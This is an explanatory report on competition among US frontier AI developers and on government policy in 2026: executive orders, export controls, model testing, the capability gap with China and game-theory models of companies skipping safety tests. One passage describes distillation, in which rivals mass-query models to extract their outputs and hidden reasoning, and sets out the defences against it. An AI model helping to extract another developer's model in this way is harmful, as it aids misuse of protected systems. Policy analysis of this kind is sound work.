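# Competition between frontier AI developers in the United States and the government's role in shaping it

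## The companies, the agencies and the powers involved

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The best-known are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The federal government urges them to keep the United States ahead of other countries, buys their products and tests their models, and since June 2026 it has delayed or limited some of their releases on security grounds. The companies, the administration and its critics all have a stake in whether this security review strengthens or weakens the American position, and they disagree about which it does.

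### The developers

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic makes Claude, Google's DeepMind division makes Gemini, Meta makes Muse, and xAI, which now belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, makes Grok. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a critique from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, places OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead and lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as also developing frontier models.

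The Epoch Capabilities Index is one broad measure of the distance between the developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiles it by combining results from many tests of language models into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Epoch counted 17 changes of lead from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, through June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* in The Decoder. Epoch AI notes in a separate comparison with China that all the leaders were American.

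The count goes by model, so it presumably includes cases where a company beat its own best score, as OpenAI did when GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 passed GPT-5.4 Pro from March. Some leads are also too small to mean much. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 161.0, with uncertainty ranges that both run from about 158 to about 170. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 155.1, Meta's Muse Spark 154.6 and a test version of xAI's Grok 4.3 148.9. Anthropic's best score rose by about 11 points between November 2025 and June 2026, so Google's and Meta's gap of about six points amounts to a few months of progress. In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were level at the top and the other three companies were close enough to catch up. The count stops before OpenAI's GPT-6 of September and GPT-6.2 of November.

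### What they compete for

Release dates matter a good deal when leads are this short. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and the two scored 0.3 points apart on Epoch's index. Under the June 2026 executive order, the government could have access to a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other early users. A 30-day wait would use up more than half of a median stay at the top if a rival did not have to wait as well.

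They also compete on price. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports, and the company has told investors that more cuts are possible. Their customers differ somewhat. OpenAI has about 100 million paying ChatGPT users, roughly 8.5% of its weekly users, and has begun to sell advertising. Anthropic owes much of its growth to Claude Code, a tool for software developers, and OpenAI has been pushing into that market too.

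Only Anthropic's finances are public in any detail, because it listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Its figures below come from Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026), PYMNTS and Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private. Its quarterly revenue figure comes from one unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Its operating loss comes from PYMNTS, which cites a report by The Information based on a single source. The remaining OpenAI figures come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a syndicated Wall Street Journal report.

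| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion (published) | about $10 billion (unconfirmed) |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% (published) | nearly 50% (unconfirmed) |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $567 million (published) | $10.9 billion (unconfirmed) |
| Valuation | about $1.5 trillion at the offer price | $1.25 trillion in its latest financing (press report) |
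| Funds | about $104.8 billion expected from November's share sales (company estimate) | more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September (company statement) |
| Computing | about $14 billion spent, January to September (press report) | about $750 billion committed by the end of the decade (press report) |

The two companies have historically calculated revenue in different ways, so the ratio of 17 to 10 is only approximate. The newest figure for OpenAI is also unconfirmed. People familiar with the matter put its annualised revenue, which adds active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, at $50 billion at the end of November. That was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. According to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), OpenAI told investors in October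 to expect $70 billion by the end of the year, which would require an increase of $20 billion in one month.

Anthropic and OpenAI both need outside capital to pay for computing power. Anthropic's public offering raised $81.3 billion, the largest sum on record, and seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of its shares. Google, a direct rival, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, each took $10 billion of these. OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027. Gupta reports in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that the company has also cut its current fundraising goal from about $30 billion to about $20 billion. Rivals also rent computing power from one another. Anthropic pays SpaceX, which owns xAI, $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs until May 2029, though either side can leave at 90 days' notice, according to an analysis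 by the investment site InterCapital that cites SpaceX's share prospectus.

Competition for staff is harder to measure. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* cites an estimate by the research firm Sacra that around 2,800 Anthropic employees could hold vested shares worth at least $1 million before tax. A rival has to offer a great deal to hire them, although employees with that much money can also afford to leave. Anthropic lists hiring and retention among the uses of the money it raised.

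### The government's four roles

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, is the most important customer in this dispute, and it can reward or punish a developer by changing supplier. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude, the department announced that it had shifted at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers' models. It had also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of the company's products in defence work. The government typically reserves this designation for foreign adversaries, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Anthropic is contesting it in court.

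Two government bodies test AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models by agreement with their developers. Earlier NIST agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency and did not include every frontier company. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence agency, works in secret. Under Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, the NSA's director uses a classified benchmark of cyber capability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order gives the director of NIST a consulting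 role and does not mention CAISI.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, administers export controls, which legally require a government licence before foreign persons receive a technology. In AI, the bureau had mostly applied these controls to chips. Licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November show that by May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had yet shipped (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 12 June 2026 the department applied export controls to AI models themselves, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the company had to withdraw them from public use. The department also houses CAISI, so a developer thinking of refusing a voluntary test has to consider that the same department can cut off its foreign sales.

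The White House acts as convener. On 29 September 2026 it brought six technology companies together to sign an accord on internal controls and outside audits, and on 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes both. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force, which has 120 days to report. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Although the accord is voluntary, the government can use such meetings to press for deadlines, and on 3 December officials and the signatories agreed on a first set, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of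 AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

In practice officials do not keep to this division of labour. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported in June that Amazon took its worries about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing, and that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. Axios described the result as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. Developers therefore need to know more than which agency has the formal power.

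### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the President to executive branch agencies. It can set them tasks and deadlines and tell them how to use powers they already have, but it cannot by itself put a new legal duty on a private company. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, gives the example of Order 14434 of September 2026, which tells agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" but changes no statute, imposes no obligation on private parties and carries no penalty. Only Congress can change the definition in the law.

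Order 14409 has the same limits. Trump called off signing a broader version in May, reportedly after several technology executives objected, and signed a narrower one on 2 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a "voluntary framework" for early access to models. The order is subject to existing law and to funding from Congress. It puts the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but the Congressional Research Service found no specific request for the clearinghouse's funding in the budget for 2027. Orders are also easy to undo. Trump rescinded President Biden's AI order of October 2023 on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after it was issued.

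The order also provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models, meaning a rule that a company may not release a model without government permission. The order therefore creates no such requirement, but it does not forbid one based on another law, and a later section preserves the agencies' existing legal authority. That authority includes export control, which Commerce used against Anthropic ten days after the signing without relying on the order. Where Congress has given an agency broad powers, the executive can bind a company without a new statute, and the company's remedy is to negotiate or sue.

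Congress would have to pass a law to create a general duty to submit models for testing, with penalties for refusal, or a standing licensing system for domestic releases. The Congressional Research Service mentions a House bill, H.R. 6356, that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add audit requirements and wider reporting of safety incidents. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, which makes hearings and subpoenas likely. Legislation is less certain because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the new majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

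### Main federal steps, October 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Congressional Research Service |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump rescinds Order 14110 | Congressional Research Service |
| July 2025 | Trump orders a programme to promote exports of American AI | Axios |
| December 2025 | The administration agrees to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers | Lau and colleagues |
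| From February 2026 | The Pentagon and Anthropic are in dispute, including over the supply-chain risk designation | Center for American Progress |
| March 2026 | The administration issues its National Policy Framework for AI | Congressional Research Service |
| May 2026 | Trump calls off the signing of an AI security order | SiliconANGLE |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Order 14409 | Federal Register |
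| 5 June 2026 | Trump issues a memorandum (NSPM-11) on AI for national security | Congressional Research Service |
| 12 June 2026 | Commerce applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | Center for American Progress |
| 26 June 2026 | OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | Center for American Progress |
| By 8 July 2026 | The administration clears GPT-5.6 for broad release | Center for American Progress |
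| Early August 2026 | The administration reportedly completes the voluntary framework and does not publish it | Center for American Progress |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies sign the White House accord; Trump signs Order 14434 | Crowell & Moring |
| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Crowell & Moring |
| 16 November 2026 | Commerce issues an interim rule on Chinese developers' rental of restricted chips in overseas data centres | Lau and colleagues |
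| 23 November 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List of restricted foreign parties | Lau and colleagues |
| 3 December 2026 | Officials and the accord's signatories set deadlines for December 2026 and January 2027 | CNA |

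## What "national leadership in AI" means and how it is measured

American officials have justified both deregulation and security review by the need to keep the country ahead in AI. The national lead is the gap between the best American and the best foreign AI on a stated measure, such as months of capability. Officials seldom say which measure they mean, although a policy that helps the country on one measure can hurt it on another. Depending on the speaker, the leading country is the one with the best model, the most computing power, the widest adoption at home, the largest share of foreign users or the most secure systems.

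### Five meanings of leadership

The United States has the best model. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one index, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI, scored 47. But Kimi is also the top open-weight model, meaning Moonshot publishes its trained parameters and anyone can run or alter it. People who want a strong model on their own machines usually use a Chinese one, and American companies can lose these users even if their closed models get further ahead.

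Expanding computing power can reduce goodwill at home. Developers need new data centres, and Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reports that 73% of respondents in a Quinnipiac University poll said they would oppose one in their community. It also describes a backlash over electricity prices and jobs. This opposition may slow AI adoption, but it is not yet clear whether people who feel this way use AI any less.

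China is an example of domestic adoption. Developers of more than 1,100 language models are competing there in a price war, and DeepSeek and Tencent offer their chatbots for free. Free chatbots spread AI quickly but bring in little money to train the next model. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, thinks the Chinese industry might stay unprofitable until 2030, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

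A country can also win foreign customers by selling them products that help them compete with it. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, from the vendor blog Introl, explains that in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped refusing Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 chip by default and began reviewing them case by case, subject to a 25% tariff, a cap on volume and outside testing. Each chip shipped under this rule increases both American sales abroad and China's computing power.

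Security measures can also hurt users. When Anthropic withdrew Fable under export controls in June 2026, customers lost access to the product, whatever the country gained in safety.

### How official texts use the phrase

On 23 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order defines artificial intelligence but not dominance, and it names no rival. It attributes the country's position to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit, which comes closest to leadership in the sense of having the best model.

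In practice, the goal of dominance served as grounds for undoing President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Agencies had to identify any actions they had taken under that order that might hinder dominance, then suspend, revise or rescind them. The Office of Management and Budget had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. Because dominance was undefined, officials had wide discretion over what counted as an obstacle.

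The order also called for an action plan, which the White House published in July as *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan begins by describing a race for "global dominance" and predicting that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Leadership here means size, which in practice means computing power and foreign users. Consistent with this, Trump signed orders on 23 July to speed up permits for data centres and to promote exports of American AI technology. Both appear on the government's summary page, *AI Action Plan*.

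The plan compares competition in AI to the space race. The race to the Moon ended with a landing, but an AI ecosystem can always grow, so the comparison doesn't identify a point at which the United States has won and can safely slow down.

In December 2025 Trump used the argument against state AI laws. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Order 14365, says that the country is in a race with adversaries "for supremacy", that companies can win it only if they are free of cumbersome regulation, and that 50 different state regimes are cumbersome, particularly for start-ups. Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the onerous ones. States with laws on that list were to lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, as far as the law allowed.

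This reasoning again relies on the best model as the measure of leadership, since it is about developers' freedom to innovate. However, the stated policy had changed, and was now to sustain US dominance "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". Light regulation had been a means to leadership, and Trump now made it part of the goal, which makes it harder to ask whether a particular rule might help. The order contains no estimate of the American lead or of how long any state law had delayed a developer.

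Six months later, Trump added security to this idea of leadership. In the purpose clause of Order 14409, he again credited the US lead to talent and to the refusal of burdensome regulation, but he also promised rapid deployment of "the best and most secure technology" and said cybersecurity work contributed to "our global AI dominance". He used this broader idea to justify the voluntary framework for early access, whereas in January 2025 he had used the same goal to justify removing federal checks. An appeal to leadership therefore cannot settle whether security review helps the country unless the speaker specifies which kind of leadership they mean.

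### The measured gap with China

Most published figures concern the best model. Some compare China with the United States, and others compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. These comparisons overlap because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest American models are closed.

The gap between American and Chinese models is different from the gap between closed and open ones. Alibaba's Qwen 4 is Chinese and closed. Tom's Hardware notes that Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, scores 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with one of Alibaba's smaller open models. The gap between countries bears on who leads, while the other shows how soon anyone, including a criminal, can run a given capability without the developer's supervision.

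Researchers usually express the gap in months. They take the trailing model's score, look up when the leading group first reached it and count the time since. Barry did this for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index of cyber capabilities. The best open-weight model on the index was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Because the figure is based on past progress, it does not predict how long Z.ai would need to catch up, which depends on how fast both sides improve from here.

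In April 2026, NIST evaluated a range of capabilities in a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Inc. Russia summarises the result. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* includes an estimate that the browser maker Mozilla produced in September. Bloomberg Intelligence compared scores on LiveBench, a set of tests for language models.

| Date | Comparison | Result | Source |
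|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Countries: DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading American models | about 8 months | NIST, in Inc. Russia |
| September 2026 | Countries: Chinese open-weight models and the American frontier | about 4 months | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware |
| October 2026 | Countries: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's model on LiveBench | 81.1 against 83.4, or 3% | Bloomberg Intelligence, in Mint |
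| By November 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber only: GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| November 2026 | Countries: Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index | 47 against 65, or 28% | Tom's Hardware |

Two other estimates fall in the same range. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind, and in July the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

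The estimates that China was 3% behind in October and 28% behind in November are based on different models and tests. A percentage difference in test scores is also a poor measure of distance. When the leader already scores 83 out of 100, it has little room to pull away, so the gap can shrink while the leader keeps improving. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using a single set of tests to follow the gap over time, because every test reflects the period in which it was made. Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the gap fell from 15% early in the year to 9% in May and 3% in October, but that trend may overstate how far China caught up. Only three of the 15 models in the LiveBench ranking were Chinese.

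The November reports of a widening gap also rest on thin evidence. Tom's Hardware wrote that the gap could grow from between three and six months to about nine if American companies succeed in stopping Chinese developers from copying their models' outputs, but it gave no calculation. The article also presents Epoch's figure of six to seven months as a general gap in intelligence, although it covers only cyber capabilities. Artificial Analysis had just changed its index and added tests on which Chinese models do somewhat worse, including one for how often a model makes things up. New American releases such as Fable 5.2 probably did widen the gap. A lead of roughly four to eight months seems the best estimate for 2026 as a whole, but it is unclear whether the lead has grown or shrunk since October.

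Measuring the lead in months of capability leaves out price. NIST found DeepSeek V4 more economical than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue, at a fraction of the cost. A customer with routine work may well prefer last spring's level of capability at a much lower price. The United States could then lose foreign users even while it keeps its lead in quality.

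### Widening the lead by slowing the rival

A country can widen its lead in AI by slowing its rivals, even if its own AI doesn't improve. The American government slows Chinese developers by restricting their access to chips, and American companies slow them by protecting the outputs of their models.

For some years Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent them. An October 2023 rule barred exporting chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not specify whether this covered a data centre in Malaysia that rented computing time to a Chinese company. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

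The Bureau of Industry and Security targeted such rentals with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. The same requirement applies if the data centre's customers are companies from Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or their subsidiaries anywhere.

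"Significant" means more than 12 million points on the bureau's scale of processing performance. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times. Operators cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because the bureau adds up data centres that share resources over a network. An owner who starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after buying the chips also needs a licence. Some operators who already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one, VOA reports from the bureau's guidance.

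The Bureau of Industry and Security's official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires sellers to get a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be sent on from there. Companies with an American parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The bureau worries that Chinese companies will use rented chips to train models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage or disinformation. It does not regard the recommendation systems of online shops and social media as the same kind of threat, so it exempts them too.

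The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's analysis, reports that the bureau used to tell cloud providers that its regulations didn't cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, but it had not become law when the rule came out. The bureau still maintains that its rules have prohibited these rentals since 2023.

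The agencies also seem to have disagreed about the rule. WilmerHale sees a sign of this in the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Two meanings of leadership conflict here, because the same release commits the bureau to worldwide adoption of American technology, while the rule reduces American sales. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries.

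The expected effect on Chinese developers is large. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company would need 12 months or more between major releases, instead of the usual six, if it lost all its overseas computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could be delayed to mid-2027. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe, but the American rule also applies to data centres there. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, and one person said the rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. All of these sources are anonymous, and the estimates for Moonshot assume a complete cut-off, which may not happen. Z.ai did miss its planned date, but the rule was only days old at the time, and one of the sources partly blamed American defences against distillation.

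Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and it linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. Both companies try to detect and block such use. American developers also hide the steps a model takes to reach its answer, because a rival can learn more from the steps than from the answer.

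Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture. Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in the accusation, since they sell the models they say others are copying. But Reuters' source confirmed that the defences had slowed Moonshot, and added that the company had begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models instead. If so, Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences have partly moved the problem to their American competitors, and the country's protection depends on the strong model that is easiest to copy.

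Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two measures to take effect at different times. He told VOA that distillation helps mainly with post-training, in which developers refine a base model for particular tasks, so defences against it will delay smaller updates fairly soon. Pretraining, which gives a model its basic abilities, takes far more computing power, so he expects the chip rule to hold back the next flagship models.

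Chan expects the American lead to grow in the near term, while Chinese developers come to depend less on foreign supplies. Z.ai and DeepSeek already work with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend chips. Huawei's hardware is still far behind Nvidia's. Its coming Ascend 950DT can do about 2 petaflops (2 quadrillion calculations a second) at low precision, while Tom's Hardware gives 50 petaflops for Nvidia's Rubin R200 when it runs a trained model. Software can make up for some of that gap, and DeepSeek claims that V4.1 Flash needs only a quarter of the high-bandwidth memory that its previous generation used. The restrictions may well put the United States a year or so further ahead in model quality, but leave it with a Chinese chip industry that it can no longer hold back. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge calls 2027 the critical year for finding out whether domestic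 Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

### If one American developer has to wait

If national leadership is measured by a country's best model, the government can hold back one American developer without reducing the country's lead, as long as another developer stays at the top. Something close to this happened in June 2026, when Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored slightly higher on Epoch's general index. The best American score and the gap with China stayed the same. If the government had removed OpenAI's model instead, the best American score would have dropped by only 0.3 points, which is less than a week of progress at Anthropic's recent pace.

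The result is less reassuring by other measures. Customers who had built products on Fable had to switch or wait. A foreign customer who sees Washington force a model off the market may choose an open-weight Chinese model instead. That model is weaker, but no government can withdraw it once it is on the customer's own machines. Computing power stays the same because the data centres can run something else. Security improves if the model was dangerous, but suffers if American defenders needed it.

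The lead changes so often that a developer the government holds back today might have led next month. A delay of a few weeks does the country little harm as long as the other developer keeps improving, but a delay of many months relieves the leader of pressure and deprives the delayed company of revenue for its next model, although its customers and some of its staff would probably move to American rivals.

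How much a delay to one developer's model affects national leadership depends on how easily another developer's model can replace it. If the models do roughly the same things equally well, the delay mainly hurts one company and helps its competitor. If the delayed model is much better at something important, such as finding flaws in software, the country loses a capability that a general ranking does not show. If the delay applies to every developer, the best American model reaches its users later, whoever made it.

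### Does talk of a race bring one on?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), before most of the present policies existed, that the rhetoric of an AI race is dangerous in itself, apart from the dangers of an actual race and of somebody winning it. A government that believes the winner will take the benefits starts to see precautions as lost time and cooperation as a concession. Its rival hears the rhetoric and hurries as well, which seems to confirm the original fear. Both sides may end up racing, cutting precautions or releasing systems sooner because the other might get there first.

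*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* presents a more recent version of the criticism. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, spoke with people in Washington who wanted stricter export controls so that the United States would be far enough ahead to slow down. When Qian asked how far would be enough, no one had a clear answer. Evaluations had consistently put Chinese models behind over the previous year, yet people kept describing China as catching up or even winning. Qian thinks they mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities, and warns that "get ahead first" can become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

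Defenders of the language reply that the rivalry exists whatever anyone calls it. Chinese and American developers compete for the same customers, and American officials fear military uses of Chinese models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports a slower pace of development, but in an essay that Qian quotes, he argues that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Anthropic would benefit from measures against its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check his estimate of the threat but does not refute his argument.

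The reply is right that the competition is real, but that does not make every rule too burdensome, which is roughly what Trump concluded in the order against state laws. Race language has not ruled out all precautions, since Trump himself presented security review as a contribution to dominance in June 2026. Qian's objection is harder to answer, because the government could name a sufficient lead but has not. A 30-day delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of four to eight months, and only if the developer stopped all other work while it waited.

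## Why competing developers may cut safety, and what a government can change

Developers that overtake one another every few weeks have a reason to hurry, but they are racing only if fear of a rival makes them cut precautions or release sooner. Competition doesn't always cause a race, and it sometimes makes products safer.

### Racing and ordinary competition

Companies in most markets compete without making their products more dangerous. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, explain this with the economics of product safety. Customers who can tell how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one or buy from someone else. The seller also risks a damaged reputation, lawsuits and tighter regulation. Competition can then give a company more reason to take care, because unhappy customers can switch to a rival.

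Askell and colleagues think these incentives are weaker in AI. Customers can't inspect a complex model, and they learn from its failures only after harm is done. Developers may also misjudge the risk. Much of the harm can fall on people who aren't customers. If criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, the hospital may never have bought anything from the developer, and so has no business to withdraw.

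Outsiders find it hard to tell racing from ordinary competition. Anthropic and OpenAI released models on the same day in February 2026, which is consistent with both companies having finished their planned tests and simply competing for attention. It is also consistent with one of them racing, by dropping a test to avoid coming second.

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they don't race to the bottom, with each company cutting safety because the others have. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the minimum level of safety to one that regulators and customers accept. The companies still compete above that minimum. A safety rule for AI could likewise leave developers free to compete on price and quality.

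Companies' complaints about competitive pressure don't always justify government intervention. A price war hurts all sellers, who would like it to end, but customers gain from it and antitrust law protects it. Racing on safety is different because it hurts the public as well as the companies.

### Two developers and a month of testing

Suppose developers A and B have each finished a model and must decide whether to test it for an extra month. The numbers are invented and represent what each company expects to earn, allowing for the chance that an untested model goes badly wrong.

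| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 70 |
| A skips | A 70, B 20 | A 35, B 35 |

If B tests, A earns 70 by skipping and 50 by testing. If B skips, A earns 35 by skipping and 20 by testing. A earns more by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both skip and earn 35, although each would have earned 50 if both had tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

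Promises don't solve the problem, because a developer that trusts its rival's promise gains 20 by breaking its own. A rule that makes both test raises each developer's payoff from 35 to 50. A company can therefore sincerely ask the government for a rule it would not follow alone.

The government could get this result without forbidding anything. A fine of more than 20 for skipping the test would make testing the better choice for both companies. With a fine between 15 and 20, one company would test while the other skipped the test and paid the fine. The government could also make the test cheaper or shorter, for instance by supplying expert staff, which would reduce what a company gains by skipping it.

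Developers also compete over repeated releases. Suppose each can see whether the other tested, and each would stop testing for good if the other skipped it. A company that skips testing gains 20 once and loses 15 at every later release. Testing is then worthwhile if each release matters at least four-sevenths (57%) as much to the company as the one before. Two patient companies could keep testing without a rule, but not if skipping is easy to hide or one of them thinks the current release will decide the whole contest.

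If there is also a foreign rival that the rule does not bind, it wins some of the two American developers' customers while they wait, taking a sum from each developer. If it takes 10, each is left with 40, which is still better than the 35 each would have if both skipped the test. If it takes 15, the rule gains them nothing. If it takes more than 15, both would have been better off skipping the test.

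The threshold is 15 because the rule was worth that much to each company before the foreign rival appeared. If untested models were more dangerous, so that skipping together brought in only 25 each, the rule would benefit each company until the rival took 25 from it. Whether security review weakens the American position therefore depends on both the loss to foreign rivals and the damage that testing prevents. A month's wait would not let Chinese developers catch up, but they could still win over customers who care mostly about price. The government can also reduce the loss by slowing the foreign rival or by getting the rival's government to accept a similar rule.

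These sums include only what the two companies earn. If an untested model would harm other people, the rule may still benefit the country even when the foreign rival takes more than 15. If customers badly need the new model, a month without it may hurt the country more than the companies' earnings show.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

The two developers in the example have equal ability. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race to build the first transformative AI, in which only the first success counts. The model allows for any number of teams, and their abilities can differ.

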